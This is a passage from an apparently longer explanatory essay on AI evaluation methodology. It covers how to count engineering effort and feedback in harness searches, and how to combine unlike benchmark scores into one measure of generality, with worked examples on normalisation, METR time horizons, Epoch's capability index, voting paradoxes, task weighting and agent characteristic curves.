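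Some feedback, however, is part of the task rather than preparation. A player who presses a key and sees a door open learns from the task itself, as did the people who set ARC-AGI-3's baseline. The hidden tests that scored every round of Lin and colleagues' search are more like an answer key, which a worker would not have. A fair rule is to allow the system whatever feedback the human baseline group received and to record anything beyond that as preparation. Under this rule, the feedback in Continual Harness's single run through each game does not count as preparation. Wang and colleagues' game results need a note, because the experiment kept the best score a model reached within its 2,000 actions, while each person had one attempt.

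Systems also differ in how much they gain from each scored attempt. Across the harnesses that Qian and colleagues collected for GPT-5.4 mini, the number of tests a builder ran was only weakly correlated with the final score (0.17). More reasoning helped, with Claude Opus 4.7 averaging 71.1% as a builder at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% at its highest. A system that needs five scored attempts rather than 500 has an advantage on tasks where few are available.

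For an automatic search, testers should therefore add computing and access to scores to the record of hours and test runs:

- The count of attempts should include discarded runs and those the researchers used while designing the search.
- Computing costs should separate building the harness from using it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one search by GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost less than a dollar and still added 9.4 points.
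- The description of access should say which tasks the builder could score itself on, whether it saw only a total or every failed test, and who produced the answers.
- If one model built the harness for another, the result should name both.

A buyer can then look at the human hours, and a reader who prefers Chollet's definition, which also accounts for practice, can use the other figures.

The same report should compare the new harness with plain retrying, since a harness that does no better than five attempts in the old one was not worth the money. Several studies already follow other parts of this practice. *HarnessCompass* (2026) limits its search to 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, tests on the other 450, and reports how many rounds the search took. In one experiment, *Bad Genius* (2026) holds back 21 of its 51 software tasks until each method has settled on a final harness. *Multi-Task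 Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports the tokens, time and cost of its searches, and tests the results on five benchmarks not used in the searches.

Unfamiliar benchmarks are the best check on a harness like GPT-5.6 Sol's, which has separate instructions for each known type of task. If the harness's gain disappears on a new type of task, the search has to run again for every new job, and each search should count in full toward that job's custom engineering. If the gain survives, the model has built a general-purpose harness, and the search should count only once, like the work of the engineers who wrote Codex.

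## Turning scores on unlike tasks into one number

Testers get a separate result for each task, which may be a share of invoices, a number of points in a game, or the time a job took. To combine these into one score for the system, testers have to put them on a common scale, and their choice of scale can decide which of two systems looks better.

### Why the scores don't add up

Adding a score of 96% on invoices to 300 game points gives a meaningless number that would change if the game's designer awarded ten points per coin instead of one. Percentages aren't directly comparable either, because a percentage point is much easier to earn on some tests than on others. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of school competition problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of far harder math problems.

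The score also depends on whether testers measure accuracy or errors. Suppose the median clerk enters 96% of invoices correctly and the system enters 98%. Measured by accuracy, the system is about 2% better than the clerk. Measured by errors, it is twice as good, because it makes two errors per hundred invoices and the clerk makes four.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts measuring AI capability with measuring temperature. One extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal steps. A person who gets six maths questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who gets four. Averaging raw scores treats these steps as equal, so the result depends partly on how each test's author set the marks.

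### Dividing by the human score

Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games have long dealt with this by comparing each result with a person's. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the method to Mnih and colleagues, who introduced it in 2015:

human-normalised score = (system's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. A result of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means as good as the human baseline. Subtracting the random score matters in games where even random play scores well. If random play scores 90 points and people score 100, a system with 95 points gets 0.5, whereas dividing its score by the human score would give 0.95.

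Dividing each score by a human baseline removes the units, but the ranking of the averages can then depend on which people set the baseline. Suppose people score 10 in a ball game and 100 in a maze game, and random play scores zero in both. System X scores 10 and 90, and system Y scores 30 and 50, so Y has the higher average, 1.75 to 0.95. The testers then repeat the study with people who are better at the ball game and worse at the maze, and get baselines of 60 and 50. X now has the higher average, 0.98 to 0.75, although neither system has changed.

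| Human baseline (ball, maze) | System | Ball game | Maze game | Mean | Mean, each score capped at 1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | X | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 and 100 | Y | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 60 and 50 | X | 0.17 | 1.80 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 60 and 50 | Y | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

With the original baseline, Y has a higher mean score than X, 1.75 to 0.95. Y leads only because it scores three times the human level in the ball game, while in the maze it scores half the human level. With the new baseline, X has the higher mean, 0.98 to 0.75.

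The ranking flips because dividing by the baseline also sets each game's weight. With baselines of 10 for the ball game and 100 for the maze, a point in the ball game is worth ten points in the maze. With baselines of 60 and 50, it is worth slightly less than one maze point. When testers choose whom to compare the systems with, they therefore also choose how much each game counts, even if they don't intend to.

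Capping each score at 1 stops a very high score on one task from making up for a low one on another. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of Atari-playing agents, uses a version that also raises negative scores to 0, and credits it to Badia and colleagues (2020). In the example, the cap puts X ahead under the original baseline, 0.95 to 0.75, but puts Y ahead under the new one, so capping doesn't protect the ranking from a change of baseline either.

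The geometric mean gives the same comparison whichever baseline is used. Testers calculate it by multiplying the scores together and taking the square root for two tasks, the cube root for three, and so on. Y's geometric mean is 1.29 times X's in both halves of the table, because a new baseline divides both systems' scores on a task by the same number. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for this reason for comparing computers by their speed relative to a reference machine. They argued that the ordinary mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

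A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however well the system does on other tasks, and zeros are common on hard tests. In the spring of 2026, leading models scored 0% on many ARC-AGI-3 games. Testers could replace each zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number they choose. If one of three task scores is zero, replacing it with 0.001 instead of 0.01 cuts the result by more than half. A system that plays worse than chance has a negative normalised score, for which the geometric mean may not exist.

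Its stability also doesn't make it a good measure of generality. Under the original baseline, Y gets 1.22, which looks better than human, although Y is half as good as people at the maze. Someone choosing a computer may accept less speed on one program for more on another, but that trade doesn't suit someone asking how wide a range of tasks a system can do at human level.

### Outliers and the middle half

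Atari researchers ran into the problem of outliers early. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) notes that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are relatively easy for learning programs, and that their exceptionally high scores in these games inflate the mean. Many researchers therefore reported the median score across games instead.

The median was also unreliable because training involves a lot of luck, and researchers often trained each program only a few times. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, took 100 training runs of each program and repeatedly drew small sets from them, treating each set as a separate study. Medians from published studies, which had used between 5 and 20 runs, could lie far above or below the expected value. Medians remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs.

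Agarwal and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It varies much less than the median from one set of runs to another, and Atari researchers were still using it in November 2026.

For measuring generality, though, it leaves out the wrong information. Suppose an uneven system scores 0 on two tasks, 1 on four and 5 on two, while an even system scores 1 on all eight.

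| Summary | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean, each score capped at 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks at human level | 75% | 100% |

The interquartile mean gives the two systems the same score because it drops the uneven system's two total failures along with its two highest scores. That is reasonable when researchers want to know whether one training method typically beats another, but a measure of what a system can do needs to include its failures.

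### Pass or fail at human level

The last row of the table and the effort curve both use the crudest scale, which records only whether a system reaches the human baseline on a task. The result doesn't depend on whether the testers record accuracy or errors, or on how many points the game awards per coin, because the clerk and the system rank in the same order either way. The results also need no further conversion, because a pass on the invoices and a pass on the maze both mean that the system reached the human baseline.

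The drawback of this rule is that near misses count as failures. X and Y each pass one task out of two under both baselines, so they tie. X scored 90 in a maze where people score 100, yet it fails there just as Y does with 50 or a system would with 0. Testers who also measure engineering effort can recover some of this information, since a system that is 10% short will often need less work than one that is much further behind.

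A pass mark is also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If the testers' sample of people had scored 90 in the maze instead of 100, X would have passed both tasks, but its capped mean would have risen only from 0.95 to 1. Testers with an uncertain baseline should therefore report the count of passes at several pass marks, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the people they tested.

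### Human time as a common unit

METR puts tasks on a common scale by the time they take people. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits this curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t)

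Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and α and β are the values that best fit the model's results. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so:

50% time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

If α is 7 and β is 1, the model's horizon at a 50% chance of success is 128 minutes. At an 80% chance, the log-odds are about 1.39, and the horizon falls to 49 minutes.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how much set-up a model needs to do it, and the two can differ widely. In Dwarkesh Patel's example, a biologist can classify a dot on a slide in seconds, but training a model to do it might take weeks. A programming job might take a person ten hours, yet a model may need only a paragraph of instructions. The formula also leaves out the work METR does before a test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first uses a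 small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures. As Starace noted, METR has done more of this work for some models than for others.

It is hard to measure how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically tried each of METR's 228 tasks, and that METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Leaving out people who failed makes a task look shorter than it is. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failures, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling speed changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

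Equal proportional increases in human time also aren't equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

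A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work, so its horizon on one kind of task is a poor guide to its horizon on another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Eight months earlier, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, which probably explains much of the gap. Even within OpenAI, the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models.

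By 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest problems in the set. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models still did worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

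Another possible unit is money, which, unlike difficulty, can be added across tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same cost. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. With this method, testers could add the cost of setting up a system to its running costs, though they would first need a record of the engineers' hours.

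### A hidden ability behind many benchmarks

For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI assumes that every model has one underlying level of ability and estimates that level from the model's scores on many benchmarks. Individual benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so an index that combines old and new ones can track progress for longer. The version in Epoch AI's overview combines 41 benchmarks.

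The basic formula is a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores on it rise with ability. Epoch estimates these by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. It links benchmarks to one another through models tested on more than one of them. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a new benchmark, the method gives that benchmark a high difficulty, and doing well on it then counts for more.

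Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. The formula predicts a score of 12% for a model at 140, 50% for one at 150 and 88% for one at 160. Models at 170 and 180 would score 98% and almost 100%, so the benchmark hardly separates them and Epoch has to use harder ones to compare them.

On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-justified ranges for each score and allows direct comparisons between models. For instance, Epoch can now estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved most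 recent scores by only about a point.

The ECI makes a strong assumption by treating performance as a single ability. Before the change of method, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software alone, so the overall figure would mislead a buyer who wants a model for programming. The ECI also has no human baseline and doesn't account for the engineering behind each score.

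The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a model with a perfect score would need infinite ability. Epoch therefore has to treat 100% as a slightly lower score, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of that score affects the results. Under the logistic formula with a steepness of 0.2, a score of 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 35 points above.

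Points on the ECI also have no natural size. Lewis compares them with IQ points, whose size depends on statistical assumptions, so going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That comparison holds only if a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as a point lower down, though stretching the scale wouldn't change the order of the models.

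### Letting the tasks vote

Another approach uses only the order of the systems on each task, not how much better one is than another. It treats each task's ranking as a ballot and combines the ballots with a voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight such rules for language benchmarks. Voting avoids the problem of units, since a ranking is the same whether the testers count coins or points, but it is subject to paradoxes long known from elections.

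Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found one in results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their voters are measures of quality rather than tasks, but the logic is the same. On formal logic, three models finished in these orders:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
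| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. This cycle means that majority voting gives no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of measures, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison contains one.

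Averaging each model's ranks always gives a winner, but adding a weak model can reorder the others. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third overall out of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and Claude 3 Opus fell behind GPT-3.5 overall.

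The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. With at least three systems and two tasks, no rule that works only from rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a consistent overall order.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the overall order.
- No single task always decides the result.
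- Whether X finishes above Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two, whatever other systems take part.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings is perfect for every conceivable set of rankings, but real benchmarks don't produce all of these sets. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent order if the rankings are, for example, "single-peaked". Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed in one line, such as from small to large, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are on either side of its top choice. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or about 41%. Testers can run the same check on their own results before they rely on a majority vote.

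The theorem also covers only rules that ignore the size of a win. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) cites the economist Amartya Sen, who considered people's degrees of preference and found that workable rules start to appear when some of the conditions are weaker. For benchmarks, using the size of a win brings back the problem of units, because knowing that X won by 40 points in the maze and lost by 20 in the ball game helps only if a point means the same in both games.

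Counting the tasks on which a system reaches human level avoids both paradoxes. The counts can't form a cycle because they are numbers, and adding Llama-2 to the list can't change any other system's count. The count uses each system's position relative to people as well as the order of the AI systems, and the people stay in the comparison whichever systems are added or removed. Systems can still tie, as X and Y did, and a different human baseline can still reorder them.

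### Combining hours of set-up

Engineering hours are in the same unit on every task, unlike scores, but averaging them can still fail. If a system leaves even one task unsolved, as system A did with the jewellery task, its hours have no ordinary mean. The geometric mean is zero if any task needs no set-up.

Testers could convert hours into a score such as 1 ÷ (1 + hours), which gives 1 for a task that needs no custom engineering and 0 for a task on which the system never reaches human performance. Suppose system P enters invoices with no set-up but never learns to value jewellery, and system Q needs three hours of set-up for each task. P's average score is 0.5 and Q's is 0.25. If the testers count in eight-hour working days instead, P still gets 0.5 but Q gets 0.73, so changing the unit reverses the ranking.

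A cap has the same weakness. If the testers count every task that takes more than four hours or never succeeds as four hours, P averages two hours and Q three. If they raise the cap to ten hours, P averages five and Q still three. P has the lower average only if the cap is below six hours, so choosing a cap means judging how bad failure is.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and nobody knows how long they will live. They usually publish the whole survival curve, often with the median survival time. The effort curve is the equivalent here. If testers also want a single figure, the median is the safest, because it needs only the order of the tasks by engineering time. An unsolved task counts as longer than all the solved ones, whether it would have taken a hundred hours or a thousand.

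The same method works within a task. If ten engineers each get eight hours and three fail, the testers should count the failures as "over eight hours" and take the median of all ten. Averaging only the seven who succeeded would repeat the error ErnestScribbler corrected in METR's human times.

If a system fails on more than half of the tasks, its median is "not reached", so a system that solves 40% of tasks gets the same score as one that solves 5%. The median also hides failures on fewer than half of the tasks. A system that does six tasks out of ten with no set-up and never manages the other four has a median of zero hours, while a system that does all ten after half an hour of set-up each has a median of half an hour. Ranked by the median alone, the first system is more general, even though it fails on four of the tasks.

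Testers who report a median should therefore also report the share of tasks on which the system did not reach human performance, and how long they tried. In the example, one system's result would be "median 0 hours, 4 of 10 tasks not reached after 40 hours each" and the other's would be "median 0.5 hours, all tasks reached". The choice between them depends on whether the four unreached tasks matter.

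## Choosing and weighting the tasks

Whether a failed task matters depends on how the tasks were chosen and weighted. The table below uses invented weights for four jobs to score two systems that have had no set-up. One system can only enter invoices, and the other can do only the other three jobs.

| | Each job counts equally | Weighted by pay | Weighted by how often the job comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
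| Entering invoices | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Drafting a tenancy contract | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Planning a hospital rota | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Valuing antique jewellery | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| **Score of the invoice system** | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| **Score of the other system** | 75% | 60% | 20% |

The system that does three of the four jobs scores far above the other system if the testers count each job once, and far below it if they weight each job by how often it comes up.

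### Why a list can't cover everything

If testers included every possible task to avoid choosing among them, all systems would tie, as the "no-free-lunch" theorems prove. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) illustrates this with someone who eats oatmeal every morning and predicts whether it will be tasty, using only their experience of earlier mornings.

There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty over three mornings. Someone who always predicts a repeat of the day before makes no mistakes on the second and third mornings in two sequences, one mistake in four, and two mistakes in two. Someone who always predicts the opposite gets the same counts. So does anyone with a more complicated rule, because whatever has happened so far, half of the possible sequences continue with a tasty bowl and half don't. If all sequences are equally likely, every method is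 wrong half the time on average.

A similar theorem holds for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that a method that does particularly well on one set of problems must do correspondingly badly on the rest.

The systems would also tie on the amount of custom engineering they needed. If the correct ledger entries had no relation to what is on the invoices, an engineer would have to type in every answer, whichever system the firm had bought.

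Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie on average only if reshuffling which answer goes with which input always gives another problem in the set. They argue that the problems people care about are unlikely to form such a set. Invoices would meet the condition only if a world where the right entries were shuffled at random among the pages were as likely as ours.

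Giving every conceivable problem the same weight also puts nearly all of the weight on noise, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence, because there are too few short programs.

Generality therefore has to mean generality over a chosen range of tasks, which is why Chollet's formula includes a scope. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a definition of intelligence that assumes more regularities covers fewer problems but allows a system to solve them more efficiently.

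### Weighting by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to keep every task that a computer can produce and let a formula set the weights. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ over environments μ [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. One 10-bit environment has the same weight as 1,024 20-bit environments combined.

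Real jobs hardly count under this formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. An accounting package would take millions of bits to describe, so an agent's skill with invoices would make practically no difference. The formula also weights tasks by how simple they are to state, which can be very different from how easy they are to do. Go, for example, has short rules but is hard to play well.

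The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. If changing the language lengthens one environment's program by 20 bits, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million. For this reason, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is more encouraging. It describes a practical test that uses random programs from one simple language as environments. Agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the language did not alter the overall pattern. But the researchers tried only that language and its close variants, so their results are weak evidence about languages in general.

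Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Someone can accept the rule as a guide to which explanation is likely to be true without accepting that simple tasks matter more when judging a system.

### Weighting by pay and by frequency

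Pay is a more practical basis for weights, and Davidson used it to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 take their tasks from paid work. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and had experienced professionals compare the models' work with a human expert's. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients.

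Their first results were very different. On GDPval, graders judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's in just under half of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, but the contrast still matters because the two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other and both are meant to represent economically valuable work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include animation, architectural design and games. The projects also tend to be longer, and the two benchmarks judge success differently.

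Pay has another drawback as a weight, because AI can change it. If a system makes invoice entry almost free, people will earn less from it, and the task's weight will fall just as the system becomes able to do it. Davidson avoided this by fixing his weights at 2020 pay. Pay also gives no weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children or filling in a tax return.

Weighting tasks by how often people meet them would include unpaid work, but the weights would differ between, for example, a nurse and a bookkeeper. Rare but important tasks, such as calling an ambulance, would get little weight. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, notes that humans don't all face the same set of tasks, and that many psychological tests use abstract puzzles for this reason. These puzzles are fairer to people from different backgrounds, but they are narrow enough that developers can build AI systems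 that specialise in them.

Each of these weights suits a different purpose. An employer wants tasks weighted by pay, while someone buying a household assistant wants them weighted by frequency. Neither needs a universal weight, but both need to know which one the testers used.

### Near-duplicates and tasks picked because AI fails

Testers who count every task equally still give more weight to abilities that appear in several tasks. If six of ten jobs consist of reading printed forms, a system that can do nothing else scores 60%. If the testers merge those six jobs into one, it scores 20%.

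*ARC-AGI-3* checked for near-duplicate games by comparing the programs that solve them. It treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The same check could be used on office work, but it would miss a lot of overlap. If a program for reading invoices takes 600 lines, one for reading receipts takes 500, and one that reads both takes 700, the joint program is only 36% shorter than the 1,100 lines of the separate ones. The check would therefore accept invoices and receipts as different tasks, even though adding receipts to the invoice program takes only 100 more lines.

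A graded rule would reflect the overlap better. Since 100 of the 500 lines for receipts are new, receipts could count as a fifth of a task. But the result depends on the order. If receipts come first, 200 of the 600 lines for invoices are new, so invoices would count as a third of a task. Testers could average the results from the two orders.

A list can also be unfair because of how its makers searched for tasks. Take a system that can do 900 out of 1,000 ordinary tasks. If a benchmark designer looks for tasks that people can do and the system can't, the benchmark will consist of the other 100, and the system will score 0%. A rival that fails 100 different tasks instead will score 100%. The benchmark will show that the first system has gaps, but greatly understate how general it is.

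ARC Prize openly aims at such gaps. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AI, which it calls a moving target that requires new versions. Scores under 1% at launch therefore didn't mean that the models could do less than 1% of what people can do. Nor do the near-perfect scores that followed show that AI has reached human level, since there may be gaps the designers didn't look for.

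Other selection methods favour AI. For example, a list of only tasks whose answers a program can check would probably make a system seem to need less custom engineering than it does in ordinary work, because such tasks suit training well.

### Plotting success against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to sort the tasks by difficulty before averaging anything. For each difficulty *h*, testers record the share of tasks that the system solves, ψ(h). The resulting graph is the system's *agent characteristic curve*, from which they calculate:

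- capability Ψ = the area under the curve, ∫ ψ(h) dh
- M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which grows when the successes are on harder tasks
- spread = √(2M − Ψ²)
- generality = 1 ÷ spread

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. The spread grows when a system fails easy tasks but makes up for it by solving harder ones. In these invented examples, difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

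| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to 4, and half of the tasks from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 80% of the tasks at every difficulty | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |

The first three systems are equally capable but differ greatly in generality. The fourth is the most capable but much less general than the second, because it fails a fifth of even the easiest tasks. Those failures may be scattered, or the system may be unable to do one whole kind of task.

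Capability and generality can also be separate in real systems. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two of the programs, built around arithmetic progressions, did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series that fitted their pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. In another, 496 people solved mazes, and the correlation between their capability and a rescaled version of generality was only 0.03.

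Capability and generality are more closely linked when effort is limited. In Hernández-Orallo's simulations, their correlation was 0.06 with no selection and 0.67 when he selected for both high capability and low effort. Covering the easy tasks first takes the least effort for a given capability, so limiting effort favors general systems.

This method gives equal weight to each level of difficulty, however many tasks it contains. It also reduces the problem with Legg and Hutter's weights. If difficulty is the length of the shortest solution, changing the programming language can move a task up or down the scale by a limited number of bits, but it can't multiply the task's weight a millionfold.

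Measuring generality separately also helps account for custom engineering. Hernández-Orallo calculates how much storage a system would need to hold a ready-made solution for every task up to a certain difficulty, assuming the solutions have nothing in common. It would need about 40 million bits for tasks up to a difficulty of 20 bits, and about 62 billion for tasks up to 30 bits. Builders can prepare a system for a few hard tasks this way, but not for every task up to a high difficulty, so a steep curve is better evidence of generality than a high average.

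However, a system that solves all of the most trivial tasks and nothing else is perfectly general by this definition. To find out how wide a range of tasks a system does at human level, testers have to consider capability too. They also need a difficulty scale that makes sense across jobs, and one based on human performance may not suit machines. In METR's data, for example, tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI.

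### Do AI systems that do well on one task do well on others?

The choice of tasks would matter much less if results on different tasks were correlated, as they are among people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the *positive manifold*. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained it with a single underlying factor, *g*, for general intelligence. Because of this pattern, an examiner can use a fairly short test to learn something about abilities that it doesn't include.

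Spearman also found that test scores were less strongly correlated among more able people. The average correlation was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. If the same were true of AI, a few tests would predict performance on other tasks less well as systems improved.

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this effect in a 2015 competition where programs had to play many different video games, and in a set of tiny artificial worlds inhabited by simple programs. In both, the correlation did not weaken for more capable systems. He also found no clear support for the opposite rule, that the correlation strengthens, and called for more experiments.

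The evidence for language models is mixed. Epoch AI assumes one underlying ability in its index, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that two analyses of language models found different underlying factors within months of each other. They blame the method, because adding models to the pool changes the factors. Dhar and colleagues found only loose agreement between models' results on ARC puzzles and users' preferences on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

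Benchmark scores may also be correlated across AI systems for a reason unrelated to generality. Laboratories prepare each new model for all the popular benchmarks at once, so scores can rise together even if each gain required separate work. A strong correlation among well-known tests would then be a poor guide to how much custom engineering an unfamiliar job needs.

### A profile of eighteen abilities

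Zhou and colleagues also rate difficulty, but on eighteen scales instead of one, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales grade how much a question demands of a mental ability, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five grade how much it demands of an area of knowledge. The other two grade how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. The time scale matters because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, even though it requires no more skill at arithmetic.

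The method has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its grades correlated closely with those that five people agreed on (0.86 on average).
2. Fifteen models answered the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that don't demand more of some other ability.
3. A small statistical program learned to predict from a question's demands whether a given model would answer correctly.

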